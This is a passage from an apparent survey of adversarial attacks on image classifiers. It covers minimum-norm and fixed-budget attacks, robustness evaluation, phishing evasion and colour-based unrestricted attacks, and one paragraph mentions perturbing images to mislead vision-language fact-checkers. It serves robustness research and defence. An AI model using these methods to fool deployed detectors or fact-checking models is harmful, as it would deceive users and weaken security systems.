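| MNIST | 1.396 | 14 minutes | 1.456 | 1.5 seconds |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.154 | 30 minutes | 0.150 | 4.7 seconds |
| ImageNet | 0.469 | 35 hours | 0.383 | 10 minutes |

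On ImageNet, DDN failed on 0.4% of the images with 100 steps and on none with 300. On MNIST, the slower attack still found slightly smaller perturbations.

### The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack

DDN works only for ℓ2. Croce and Hein's Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) handles ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ by improving on DeepFool's linear steps. Its objective is

minimise ‖δ‖ₚ, such that some wrong class scores at least as high as the correct class c and every pixel of x + δ is valid

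At the current point x⁽ⁱ⁾, FAB estimates the distance to the boundary of each wrong class l as

|f_l(x⁽ⁱ⁾) − f_c(x⁽ⁱ⁾)| / ‖∇f_l(x⁽ⁱ⁾) − ∇f_c(x⁽ⁱ⁾)‖_q

This is the linear formula again, with the gap between two class scores in place of w·x + b and the gradient of that gap in place of w. FAB picks the class with the nearest boundary and treats the boundary as flat. It then computes the shortest step to it from the current point, δ⁽ⁱ⁾, and from the original image, δ_orig. Both steps take the pixel limits into account exactly, while DeepFool ignores the limits and clips the result afterwards. The next point is a mixture:

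x⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾ = (1 − α)(x⁽ⁱ⁾ + η·δ⁽ⁱ⁾) + α(x + η·δ_orig), clipped to the valid range

The factor η is slightly above 1 to help the attack cross the boundary. The weight α is ‖δ⁽ⁱ⁾‖ₚ / (‖δ⁽ⁱ⁾‖ₚ + ‖δ_orig‖ₚ), capped at 0.1 on small images. Unlike DeepFool, the attack uses this weight to pull the search back towards the original image.

When the new point fools the model, FAB records it, moves a tenth of the way back towards the original and continues from there. In the example with the score 4 − z², with η set to 1 for simplicity, the first step lands on z = 2.5, as DeepFool's did. FAB then moves back to 2.35 and linearises again, which takes it to about 2.026. After one more round it reaches 2.002, and the error in the distance falls from 50% to about 0.2%.

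FAB has no step size to tune, and multiplying all of a model's scores by the same number does not affect the attack, because the number cancels in the distance formula. Its main drawback is that it needs gradients for every class, so for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, Croce and Hein suggest a version that targets one likely wrong class per run.

### Fast Minimum-Norm

Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, extended DDN's approach to ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Their attack, FMN, treats the budget itself as a variable:

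minimise ε over ε and δ, such that ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε, L(x + δ) < 0 and every pixel is valid

Here L is the margin by which the correct class leads its closest rival. FMN alternates between two updates. The ε-step changes the budget, and there are three cases:

- If the attack has not yet fooled the model, ε ← ‖δ‖ₚ + L/‖∇L‖_q, the linear estimate of where the boundary lies.
- If it has fooled the model before but the current image does not, ε ← (1 + γ)ε.
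- If the current image fools the model, ε ← (1 − γ)ε, or the norm of the best perturbation so far if that is smaller.

The δ-step then moves the perturbation in the direction that lowers the margin, δ ← δ − s·∇L/‖∇L‖₂. If the result is larger than ε, the attack replaces it with the nearest perturbation within the budget, and then clips the pixels. For ℓ0, the nearest perturbation keeps the ε largest changes and sets the rest to zero. On the linear classifier from the start of this section, the first ε-step gives the exact distance, which is 5/5 in ℓ2, 5/7 in ℓ∞ or 5/4 in ℓ1.

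DDN stretches or shrinks every perturbation to a length of exactly ε. Pintor and colleagues found this a problem for other norms, especially those that favour few changes, because it restricts how the attack explores nearby perturbations. FMN shrinks a perturbation only if it is larger than ε. It also reduces γ during the run so that the oscillation around the boundary dies out.

In the FMN paper's tests on seven MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, FMN had its largest advantage in ℓ1, and it depended less on careful tuning than its rivals. On one robust MNIST network, FAB's median ℓ1 perturbation was 14.2 with the best settings for each image and 163.9 with the same settings for all images. FMN's medians were 12.0 and 13.7. In ℓ2 and ℓ∞, FMN only matched the best existing attacks, and it sometimes did worse on robust networks, possibly because their gradients are noisy or flat around clean images.

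### Projected gradient descent and AutoAttack

Fixed-budget attacks solve an easier problem because they constrain only the perturbation δ. After each step, an attack such as projected gradient descent (PGD) can move δ back within the budget. A norm-minimising attack also has to keep the model's answer wrong, and no simple projection can ensure that.

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in a separate paper in 2020, combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and differ in the loss they maximise. The third is FAB, and the fourth is Square Attack, a black-box method that needs no gradients. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four fail.

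An attack with a fixed budget has to be rerun for each value of ε. To measure robust accuracy at five budgets on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, Croce and Hein needed 31,900 seconds with PGD and 12,093 with FAB, using 100 random starting points for each attack. They note that PGD can save time by skipping images it has already broken at a smaller budget. PGD did slightly better on larger photographs, where it lowered average robust accuracy in ℓ2 to 31.8%, compared with 33.2% for FAB.

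### Weak attacks make models look robust

Finding a perturbation that works doesn't prove that no smaller one would. The size an attack returns is therefore only an upper bound on the true minimum, and a weak attack can greatly overstate that minimum.

Defensive distillation, an early defence, trains a second network on the probabilities that a first network outputs, in the hope of making the second harder to attack. It had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's attacks then succeeded on 100% of images, on both distilled and ordinary networks, so the defence had mainly worked against the attacks used to test it.

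Rony and colleagues attacked Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network with three methods and computed its robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 1.5:

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| DeepFool | 93.1% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 73.0% |
| DDN, 1,000 steps | 69.9% |
| Smallest perturbation from any of the three | 67.3% |

Testing with DeepFool alone would have overestimated the network's robustness by at least 26 points. The last row is lower than any single attack's result because different attacks work best on different images.

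Fixed-budget attacks can fail just as badly. On a CIFAR-10 network that Pang and colleagues had proposed as a defence, PGD with cross-entropy loss gave a robust accuracy of 90.2% at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, while FAB gave 0.3%. The network's scores were so large that its probability for the correct class rounded to exactly 1, so PGD's gradient was zero. Croce and Hein divided all the scores by a million, which does not change the network's predictions. The robust accuracy under PGD fell to 12.9%, and to 2.5% with a larger step size. Pang and colleagues had reported that PGD did badly with this loss, and had claimed a robust accuracy of 31.4% using a different one.

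The same attack can give different results in different code libraries. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) summarise AttackBench, which compares 102 attacks on nine CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks under the same limit on computation. They score each attack's "optimality" by how close it comes to the best result from all the attacks combined. One self-adjusting version of PGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one library and 26% in another. They attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss.

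### Adversarial Frontiers

The obvious remedy is to run many attacks and keep the smallest perturbation found for each image. In *Adversarial Frontiers* (July 2026), Scionis and colleagues develop this idea. They use the distances from norm-minimising attacks to plot robust accuracy against every budget ε, which gives a robustness-perturbation curve. They call the curve from the best result on each image the "attack frontier". It is the lowest estimate of robustness that their pool of attacks can produce, though a stronger attack outside the pool could lower it.

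They score an attack by the area under its curve, compared with the area under the frontier:

optimality = (A − area under the attack's curve) / (A − area under the frontier)

A is the model's clean accuracy multiplied by the budget at which the frontier reaches zero. The five images in the earlier example have distances of 0, 2, 5, 9 and 12, in units of 1/255, so A is 0.8 × 12 = 9.6. The area under the frontier is the average distance, 5.6. If an attack finds a distance of 10 instead of 9 for the fourth image and matches the frontier on the others, its area is 5.8 and its optimality is (9.6 − 5.8)/(9.6 − 5.6) = 95%.

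Running the whole pool on every new model would take a lot of compute, so Scionis and colleagues set limits of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image, where a query is one forward or backward pass through the model. At each stage, a greedy procedure gives more queries to whichever attack would raise average optimality the most per extra query. The extra queries may go to the attack's main run, to random restarts, or to runs aimed at particular wrong classes.

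The resulting combinations differ by norm. The ℓ∞ combination includes FMN and a norm-minimising version of PGD that Scionis and colleagues wrote for the purpose. For ℓ2, the procedure did not select DDN from the pool, although AttackBench had ranked it among the best attacks, which can happen when a strong attack adds little to the others.

They built the combinations using 17 CIFAR-10 and ImageNet defences and tested them on 13 others, with 1,000 images for each. This table shows on how many of the 13 the combination matched or beat AutoAttack:

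| Norm | Whole curve, 4,000 queries | Whole curve, 12,000 queries | AutoAttack's usual budget, 12,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 8 | 13 | 10 |
| ℓ2 | 12 | 12 | 13 |
| ℓ∞ | 9 | 10 | 5 |

The strongest result is for ℓ2, where the combination lowered robust accuracy at the usual budget by an average of 1.5 points more than AutoAttack did. On one ImageNet defence, robust accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the combination, so a leaderboard based on AutoAttack would have overstated that defence's robustness by nearly a third.

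The results for ℓ∞ are less favourable. At the usual budget, the setting most leaderboards use, AutoAttack did better by 0.2 points on average. The whole-curve comparison also suits the new method, because AutoAttack is run at one budget at a time, so Scionis and colleagues had to run it at ten budgets and draw straight lines between the results. However, they had not tuned their own combinations for the usual budget.

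Query counts are also hard to compare. AutoAttack used between 192 and 7,006 queries per image on the 13 defences, depending mostly on how robust the model was. For a weak model it needs far fewer queries than even the 4,000-query combination, but it gives only one point on the curve.

The full curve is valuable because defences' rankings depend on the budget. Besides the 17 CIFAR-10 defences already mentioned, all ten ImageNet defences changed rank, by at least two places in ℓ∞. To compare defences without choosing a budget, Scionis and colleagues rank them by the area under their curves, but these rankings still depend on the norm. A CIFAR-10 network that Gowal and colleagues trained against ℓ∞ attacks came first in ℓ∞ but 13th in ℓ0, 14th in ℓ1 and 16th in ℓ2. Another network, trained against ℓ1 attacks, came first in ℓ1 and 16th in ℓ∞.

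Because every distance is an upper bound, extra queries can only lower a curve. If a new defence's curve after 4,000 queries lies entirely below an established defence's curve after 12,000, the evaluator can reject the new defence without running more queries. But if the new curve lies above, the evaluator can't yet conclude that the new defence is stronger, since more queries might reveal weaknesses.

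The pool contains only white-box attacks that use gradients, so it may overestimate the robustness of defences that hide or distort their gradients. AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, partly to catch such cases.

### How the norm shapes the perturbation

The linear example suggests that ℓ1 attacks succeed by making a few large changes. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested how much the attacks depend on such changes. They kept the total ℓ1 budget fixed, at 4 for CIFAR images and 20 for ImageNet, and capped how far any single value could move. They tightened the cap in stages from 255/255, which is no limit, to 2/255.

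Three ℓ1 attacks were each tested on six ordinary networks. In all 18 combinations, the attack kept at least 95% of its original success rate under some cap of 32/255 or less on the change to any single value. At the tightest such caps, the median attack kept 97% of its success, while its largest change fell by 80% and it changed nearly three times as many values. The 97% is partly a result of how the caps were chosen, so the tightness of the caps is more informative. On one ImageNet network, an attack that had succeeded on 89% of images still succeeded on 85% when no value could change by more than 4/255.

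The linear classifier shows why capping the change to each value may barely increase the size of the perturbation. If the second value can move by at most 1, moving it that far lowers the score by 4, and the attacker has to move the first value by 1/3 to lower it by the remaining 1. The ℓ1 size rises by only 7%, from 1.25 to 1.33, because moving the first value lowers the score nearly as much as moving the second by the same amount. An image has thousands of values, so an attacker who reaches the cap on one usually has many good alternatives.

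However, the attack must apply the cap during its search. When Shirian and colleagues ran FMN without a cap and then cut changes larger than 16/255 down to that size, its success rate on a CIFAR-10 network fell to 3.8%, compared with 91.9% when it applied the cap throughout. A norm-minimising attack stops just past the boundary, so removing almost any part of the perturbation is likely to make the attack fail.

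Results for adversarially trained networks were mixed. On two networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks, one ℓ1 attack kept 95% of its success only when it could change individual values by any amount. This makes sense if their training had protected them better against small changes spread over many pixels than against large changes to a few.

An attack can fall well short of the best possible result. On an ImageNet transformer, an ℓ1 attack succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and on 78.75% with a cap of 32/255. Every perturbation that satisfies the cap is also allowed without it, so the uncapped search must have missed many perturbations that would have worked.

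Nothing restricts p to the usual values. For a linear classifier and p above 1, the smallest perturbation changes each value in proportion to |wᵢ|^(1/(p−1)). With weights of 3 and 4, the change to the first value, as a share of the change to the second, is:

| p | 1 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2 | ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 0 | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 1 |

The perturbation becomes steadily more concentrated as p falls to 1, but Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, found a less regular pattern in neural networks. They ran fixed-budget attacks with p between 1 and 2 on nine network architectures and four image datasets, setting each budget so that the attack cut accuracy to a third of its normal level. They measured how much of the change was concentrated in a few pixels (sparsity) and how smoothly it varied across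 the image.

Smoothness rose with p and levelled off at about 1.4. Sparsity generally fell as p rose, but peaked at around 1.3 instead of at 1. Values of p between 1.3 and 1.5 gave the best combination of the two. The best value was about 1.3 for convolutional networks, the older standard design for images. For transformers, it varied more between models but was usually between 1.4 and 1.5.

Part of this pattern comes from the attack algorithms. Duhme and colleagues used one algorithm at p = 1 and another at every value from 1.01 upwards, because the second does not work at exactly 1. For most models, the perturbations at p = 1 changed noticeably more pixels than those at 1.01, although such a small change in p should make almost no difference. Adversarial training also had a large effect. Against networks trained this way, attacks with p close to 1 had to change almost the whole image, even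 though the norm favours changing only a few pixels.

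## The case for dropping the norm bound

Norm-minimising and fixed-budget attacks both start from an image the attacker did not choose and search for an error close to it. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) asked which real attackers would work this way. Well over fifty recent defence papers had used the fixed-budget rules, with a starting image drawn at random from the data. Many cited security as their motive, but Gilmer and colleagues could not find a real threat that fitted the rules.

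### Five kinds of attacker

They sorted attackers by what each is free to submit:

| Type of attack | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given image, with changes that people cannot detect | No compelling case found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given image, with any changes that keep its content | Streaming a pirated boxing match |
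| Non-suspicious input | Anything that people would take for a real input | Getting past face recognition at a guarded entrance |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a certain content | Image spam |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone |

Someone who pirates a live stream of a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past software that compares streams with the original. The pirate can crop the picture, add a wide border or film a television screen, and Gilmer and colleagues note that pirates already do this. Viewers will tolerate these changes because they want to see the fight.

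At the guarded entrance, a group of banned people wants to get any one of its members inside. Cameras check faces against a list, while guards make sure faces are uncovered and watch for odd behaviour. Any disguise that passes for an ordinary face will do, however much it differs from the wearer's own face, because the guards don't know what the wearer looks like.

A spammer who hides an advertisement in an image makes the image from scratch, so there is no original to measure a distance from. A thief trying to get past face recognition on a stolen phone can hold anything up to the camera.

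Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need to make an undetectable change, and found no compelling case. A subtle change may help attackers deny the attack or keep it going for longer. But if no undetectable change works, they can make a more visible one or start from a different image.

The 2018 search failed to find a case where an attacker has good reason to keep a perturbation small, but *Laundering AI Authority* proposes one. People now ask vision-language models, which answer questions about images, to judge pictures they find online. A user who asks the chatbot Grok to fact-check a picture on X assumes that the model sees what they see, so an attacker who wants a false verdict needs the picture to look normal to the user. This is a better motive for small perturbations than most of the older examples. Still, the user rarely has the original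 to compare, so a visible change could work if it looked like ordinary image compression.

### Easier ways to cause an error

Defence papers often describe an attacker who makes tiny changes to a stop sign so that self-driving cars misread it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that this attacker could instead put a bag over the sign, cover it with a picture of another sign or knock it over. Knocking it over requires no knowledge of machine learning, works in any light and from any angle, and fools every model. Signs fall over in the wind too, so designers already need cars that stay safe when a sign is missing. Making a sign detector resist tiny perturbations might not be worthwhile if it then makes more mistakes on ordinary signs.

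The same reasoning applies to a driver who wants to avoid traffic-camera fines. An adversarial number plate might fool the software, but a person reviewing the photograph could still read it. A spray that overexposes the plate in photographs, or fake mud, would stop both from reading it.

An attacker may not need to alter an image at all. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary images until the model gets one wrong. Many defences make this easier because they lower accuracy on unmodified images. Twitter users did something similar for fun with "Not Hotdog", a phone app that decides whether a picture shows a hot dog, fooling it with a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume.

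Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagreed with this part of the argument in a separate subsection. He wrote that, for security, the number of errors usually matters less than whether attackers can find them easily, repeat them and use them against many models. The fast gradient sign method produces a tiny set of images, but those images fool most undefended models very reliably.

Goodfellow would choose between models by estimating how often an attacker will be present. Suppose a share q of all inputs comes from an attacker who stays within the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and the rest are clean. For the undefended network and the top-ranked defended model on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard, the expected accuracy is then:

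- undefended: 94.78% × (1 − q)
- defended: 93.68% × (1 − q) + 73.71% × q

The two are equal when q, the share of inputs that attackers supply, is about 1.5%. Above that, the defended model is better. The paper gives a break-even point of 7.1% for one defence from 2018. Defences have therefore become worthwhile at a lower share of attacks, which strengthens Goodfellow's case. But the calculation assumes that attackers stay within the norm bound, and the other authors doubt that many do.

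### A harmless change with a huge norm

Even if an attacker did need to be subtle, an ℓp norm would be a poor measure of subtlety. Take a 32 × 32 greyscale image of vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, alternating between black (0) and white (1). Shift the image sideways by one pixel and move the column that falls off one edge to the other. The result still shows the same stripes, and few people would notice the difference. Yet every black pixel has become white and every white pixel black. The table compares this shift with replacing the whole image by a uniform grey of 0.5, which wipes out the stripes:

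| Norm of the change | Shift by one pixel | Replace with grey |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| ℓ1 | 1,024 | 512 |
| ℓ2 | √1,024 = 32 | 16 |
| ℓ∞ | 1 | 0.5 |

The shift is 64 times the usual CIFAR-10 budget in ℓ2 and almost 32 times the budget in ℓ∞. No two greyscale images of this size can be further apart under any of the four norms. Any budget large enough to allow the shift would also let the attacker erase the picture, so raising the budget would not solve the problem.

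Stripes are an extreme case, since neighbouring pixels in a photograph often have similar values and a shift changes them less. Gilmer and colleagues still expect a one-pixel shift to be a large perturbation in any ℓp norm for most images.

Gilmer and colleagues also tested a large, obvious change on the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.3. Despite many attempts, nobody had broken this defence with perturbations within that bound. Gilmer and colleagues let the attack change everything except the digit and a two-pixel margin around it. The network's accuracy fell to 0%, although people could still read the digits. A cruder attack drew a single line across the image at a random angle, without using the network's weights or training data. It needed a median of six queries to find an error.

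The added lines were such large perturbations that a norm bound loose enough to allow them would also allow images of other digits. Training against small-norm perturbations is therefore unlikely to stop such attacks. The result does not show that they are hard to resist, because the network might learn to ignore lines if its training data contained some. Gilmer and colleagues suggest testing for more general robustness by training a model on some kinds of harmless change and testing it on others it has never seen.

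### Science, security and the easier game

One reply is that small-norm research was never only about security. Gilmer and colleagues accept this and exempt work with other motives from their criticism. They ask authors either to describe a realistic attacker or to give a reason other than security. In a footnote, Goodfellow adds that small-norm research can be useful basic science and may help security later.

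In his slides *Attacks That Matter*, Carlini (2021) also says he cares whether researchers learn something new, and writes, "I don't care if a defense is robust." He urges them to work on real systems and notes that ℓp perturbations "don't matter" for malware.

This reply justifies the small-norm game as a scientific exercise, but it also raises the question of what researchers have learned from it. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the game began as a toy problem, and its inventors hoped that a solution would carry over to other problems. The best defences instead came from training models directly to score well in the game, and in 2018 the resulting robustness did not seem to carry over.

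Another reply is that the small-norm test is a minimum requirement. Gilmer and colleagues accept this argument and use it to check evaluations. If a model appears to do better against a strictly stronger attacker, they say, the evaluators probably used a weak attack.

Someone who posts prohibited pictures can alter them in any way that keeps their content, but may know nothing about the filter and may lose the account after one failed attempt. A white-box test at 8/255 gives the attacker full knowledge of the model but allows only small changes to each pixel, so it is not an easier version of the same problem. Gilmer and colleagues recommend starting with simple attackers, such as one who tries random changes, because a model that cannot resist them will not resist an expert with the same freedom.

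### A contest without a bound

Evaluators who drop the norm bound need another way to decide which inputs are fair. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in telling birds from bicycles, in which people would decide which inputs were fair.

Defenders would submit a model that answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". Attackers would receive the model and its code, and could submit any image. At least three people would judge each image. An attack would succeed if they all agreed that the image clearly showed one of the two objects, but the model confidently named the other. To count as clear, the object would have to fill at least half the image, with no part hidden or cut off, and it could not be a toy or a drawing.

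A model could abstain on any number of attack images. To rule out models that always abstain, the rules required each model to answer on at least 80% of a private set of clean images and to get all of those answers right. One confident mistake on a valid attack image would break the defence. The first defence to survive for 90 days would win half the prize pool.

This is a much stricter standard than robust accuracy. A model that handled 99.9% of attack images correctly would do extremely well on a leaderboard, but it would lose the contest as soon as an attacker found an image it got wrong. Letting the model abstain on images that look strange makes the standard easier to meet.

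Brown and colleagues also calculated that, even with a generous ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, at most one in 10⁴⁴⁹⁴ possible images lies within the budget of any ImageNet test image. Their formula gives a far smaller share, about one in 10⁴⁷³⁵⁴. Both figures exaggerate what the norm bound leaves out, since nearly all possible images are noise that no person could label.

The main drawback is the work of judging the images, which norm-bounded attacks avoid by reusing the original label. Brown and colleagues planned to limit each team to ten attacks a day because people had to check every image. Better tools can reduce this work, though people still have to look at the images. Fazlija (2025) released a database of attacked images and a web application into which researchers can load their own unrestricted examples for human evaluation.

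The organisers first ran a warm-up with three fixed attacks: small ℓ∞ perturbations, small ℓ2 perturbations, and a search over rotations and shifts. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, the contest's page on GitHub, lists the results for bird-or-bicycle, with each model's accuracy on the 80% of images where it was most willing to answer:

| Model | Date | Rotations and shifts | Small ℓ∞ | Small ℓ2 |
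|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet network | September 2018 | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| Hongyang Zhang and Xin Li | January 2019 | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
| Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato | December 2019 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A perfect score here is weak evidence of robustness to unrestricted attacks, because defenders knew the three attacks in advance. Brown and colleagues had shown that a worthless defence could stop both small-norm attacks. It added random noise to each image and hid the model's probabilities by rounding them to 0 or 1.

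In April 2020, the organisers were checking Qin and Uesato's entry and preparing to launch the full contest, according to Ecosyste.ms' copy of the page *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*. The code last changed on 17 September 2020, according to *openphilanthropy/unrestricted-adversarial-examples*, a listing updated in December 2025. There is no public record that the full contest ever ran, so nobody knows whether any model would have lasted 90 days. Critics of the norm bound thus lost their best chance to show that an unrestricted contest could produce measurable progress.

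### How attackers of deployed systems behave

The 2018 argument relied mostly on plausible scenarios. Researchers have since collected evidence from real attacks, and the best of it for image classifiers concerns phishing websites, which imitate a bank or an online shop to steal passwords. Some detectors compare a screenshot of a page with the real pages or logos of well-known brands. A phisher has to fool the detector and still convince the victim that the page is real.

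The title of *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) is its conclusion. The researchers worked with companies on three case studies and published screenshots of 100 phishing pages that had evaded detection. For *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (2023), Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues obtained hundreds of phishing pages from late 2022 that had got past a security company's deep-learning detector. Most were "poorly crafted", and the researchers expected most people to notice something wrong with them. When they showed a selection to 126 people, the better pages fooled most participants, including IT experts.

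That sample may have missed the most skilful attacks. The company supplied pages that its detector had classified with middling confidence, and staff then checked them by hand. If a perturbation made the detector classify a page as harmless with high confidence, that page would not have been in the sample.

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, avoided this problem by starting from pages that security firms, banks and others had reported as phishing. They ran 451,514 pages from 2021 to 2023, covering 270 brands, through several research detectors. For each of four detectors that rely on logos, they then examined 1,000 missed pages by hand:

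| Detector | Visible change | Outdated logo (included in previous column) | Logo similar to the real one | Similar logo, but comparison failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhishIntention | 55.5% | 15.4% | 44.5% | 2.8% |
| Phishpedia | 73.6% | 19.4% | 26.4% | 20.6% |
| Involution | 76.0% | 10.2% | 24.0% | 6.7% |
| PhishZoo | 35.1% | 0.8% | 64.9% | 63.3% |

Visible changes included new colours, added text, pop-ups and missing logos. Some were probably not attempts at evasion, since a phisher may have copied an old version of a page. The last column counts pages where the detector found the right logo but failed to match it, after Ji and colleagues set aside pages that failed other checks. Only these pages are good candidates for subtle manipulation. They are a small share for two of the detectors, and PhishZoo's high figure may be due more to its older matching method, which Ji and colleagues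 found unreliable, than to manipulation.

Ji and colleagues think some of the similar logos could be adversarial, partly because most of their similarity scores fell somewhat below the detectors' thresholds. This is weak evidence because every missed logo scores below the threshold by definition, and ordinary resizing or compression can lower a score. Phishers also had little reason to tune their pages against research software.

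Ji and colleagues also altered logos themselves, using real brands' pages paired with fake web addresses such as "faceb00k". Phishpedia flagged 67.7% of the pages with the original logo and 58.3% after a PGD perturbation, but only 11.4% when the logo was missing. PhishIntention flagged 23.9%, 20.0% and 0.8%, respectively. Deleting the logo takes no expertise and reduced detection far more than the gradient-based perturbation did, though it may also make some victims suspicious.

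Evidence from other fields supports the same conclusion but is weaker. *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations* reports that people on online platforms lay harmless pictures or patterns over prohibited images to get them past filters. Its benchmark simulates these tricks but does not measure how often people use them. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world attacks, mostly from a public catalogue kept by the research organisation MITRE. Academics had carried out some of them without malice, and others would not have achieved a real attacker's goals. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which concerns software that detects network intrusions, repeats an earlier finding of no concrete evidence that a real intruder has used gradients to evade detection.

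This evidence largely supports Gilmer and colleagues' description of attackers as making easy, visible changes with little interest in staying close to an original. It is weaker support for ignoring small perturbations altogether. The image evidence comes mainly from phishing pages made before the end of 2023, and investigators are least likely to notice successful attacks that are subtle. Attackers also have little reason to compute gradients while deleting a logo works, but that could change if detectors get better at handling simple tricks.

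## How attacks without a norm bound change an image

Phishers edit a page by hand and can see for themselves whether it still looks right. An automated attack cannot, so researchers have to give it a rule for which changes to make. Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, describe the goal as finding an image x* that meets two conditions:

- Ω(x*) = Ω(x)
- F(x*) ≠ F(x)

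An attack without a norm bound must change the classifier's answer while people still see the same object. A program can test whether the answer changed, but not whether people still see the same object. Researchers therefore replace the norm with a limit on the kind of change. For example, an attack may only shift colours, or may only use images that a generative model produces. Its designers trust this limit to keep the object recognisable.

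Researchers disagree about what counts as a successful attack. Many attack papers check only the model's answer. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, also asked people to label the images. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, further require that people find the altered images about as real as unaltered ones. The success rates below use each paper's own definition.

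### Shifting every colour at once

Hosseini and Poovendran's attack, often called SemanticAdv, describes each pixel by hue, saturation and value instead of red, green and blue. Hue is the position on the colour wheel, running from 0 to 1 and back to the start. Saturation is the strength of the colour, and value is the largest of the red, green and blue values. The attack adds one number, δ_H, to the hue of every pixel and another, δ_S, to every saturation. It leaves value alone. However large the image is, the search has only two variables:

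minimise |δ_S|, such that the model's answer changes

Moving the hue of a red pixel (0.8, 0.2, 0.2) a third of the way round the colour wheel turns it into a green pixel (0.2, 0.8, 0.2). The largest value is still 0.8, but two of the three values have changed by 0.6, about 19 times the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Hosseini and Poovendran chose this kind of change because people tend to name objects by their shape rather than their colour.

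The attack needs no gradients. It makes up to 1,000 attempts on an image, each with a random hue shift and a saturation shift drawn from a range that starts at zero and slowly widens. On CIFAR-10, it cut the accuracy of a standard network, VGG16, from 93.6% to 5.7%. For more than 14% of the images, the first random hue shift was enough to cause an error. The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network, which was trained against small perturbations, fell from 87.3% to 8.4%.

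Two variables give an attacker little control over which wrong class the model predicts. Targeted attacks succeeded 35.4% of the time on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019) tried the same on ImageNet in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* and succeeded 1.2% of the time.

A hue shift can also change the pattern of light and dark that people see, even though it keeps "value" fixed. Pure yellow (1, 1, 0) and pure blue (0, 0, 1) both have a value of 1, but blue looks much darker. Because the shift applies to the whole image, it can turn a face green along with the wall behind it.

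### Choosing what to recolour

Many later colour attacks use the LAB colour space, which has one channel for lightness (L) and two for colour (A and B). They also treat parts of the image differently, because a wall looks natural in many colours, while skin and sky do not.

ColorFool, which Shamsabadi, Sánchez-Matilla and Cavallaro published in 2020, is based on differences in how sensitive people are to colour across an image. According to *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* (2021), it divides the image into meaningful regions with a segmentation model, identifies those where people are sensitive to colour, and shifts pixel values in the LAB colour space. It tries random colour shifts until the target model makes a mistake. The segmentation model and a list of sensitive regions limit the changes in place of a norm bound.

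Bhattad and colleagues let a neural network choose the colours. Their attack, cAdv, starts from a colourisation network, which other researchers had trained to add natural colours to black-and-white photographs. The network takes three inputs: the lightness channel X_L, a few coloured dots as hints X_ab, and a mask M that marks where the hints are. The attack leaves the lightness channel and the network C as they are and adjusts only the hints and mask:

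minimise L(f(C(X_L, X_ab, M)), t) over X_ab and M

Here L is the cross-entropy loss for the target class t. Because the colourisation network learned from natural photographs, the colours it produces vary smoothly and mostly stop at the edges of objects.

Bhattad and colleagues group the pixels into eight clusters by colour to decide which colours to protect. The colourisation network gives a probability for each possible colour of each pixel, so they can measure how uncertain it is about each cluster. It is more certain about a road, which is almost always grey, than about an umbrella, which could be any colour. They take 50 hints with the true colours from the clusters where the network is most certain, usually four of the eight. This leaves the attack more freedom to change the colours in the other clusters.

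Changing the colourisation network's own weights made the search easier but the colours unrealistic. When the target was "golf cart", the whole picture turned green, and when it was "tench", a kind of fish, a grey road turned blue. The classifier had apparently learned to associate golf carts with grass and tench with water. cAdv therefore depends heavily on leaving the colourisation network intact, since that network is its only real guarantee of natural colour.

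With full access to the model, cAdv made each of three ImageNet networks predict the attacker's chosen class on at least 99.7% of images. The images came from ten clearly different classes, and the models had classified every image correctly before the attack. Colourings made against ResNet-50 also fooled two other networks 29% and 31% of the time, compared with 17% and 13% for an earlier small-norm attack.

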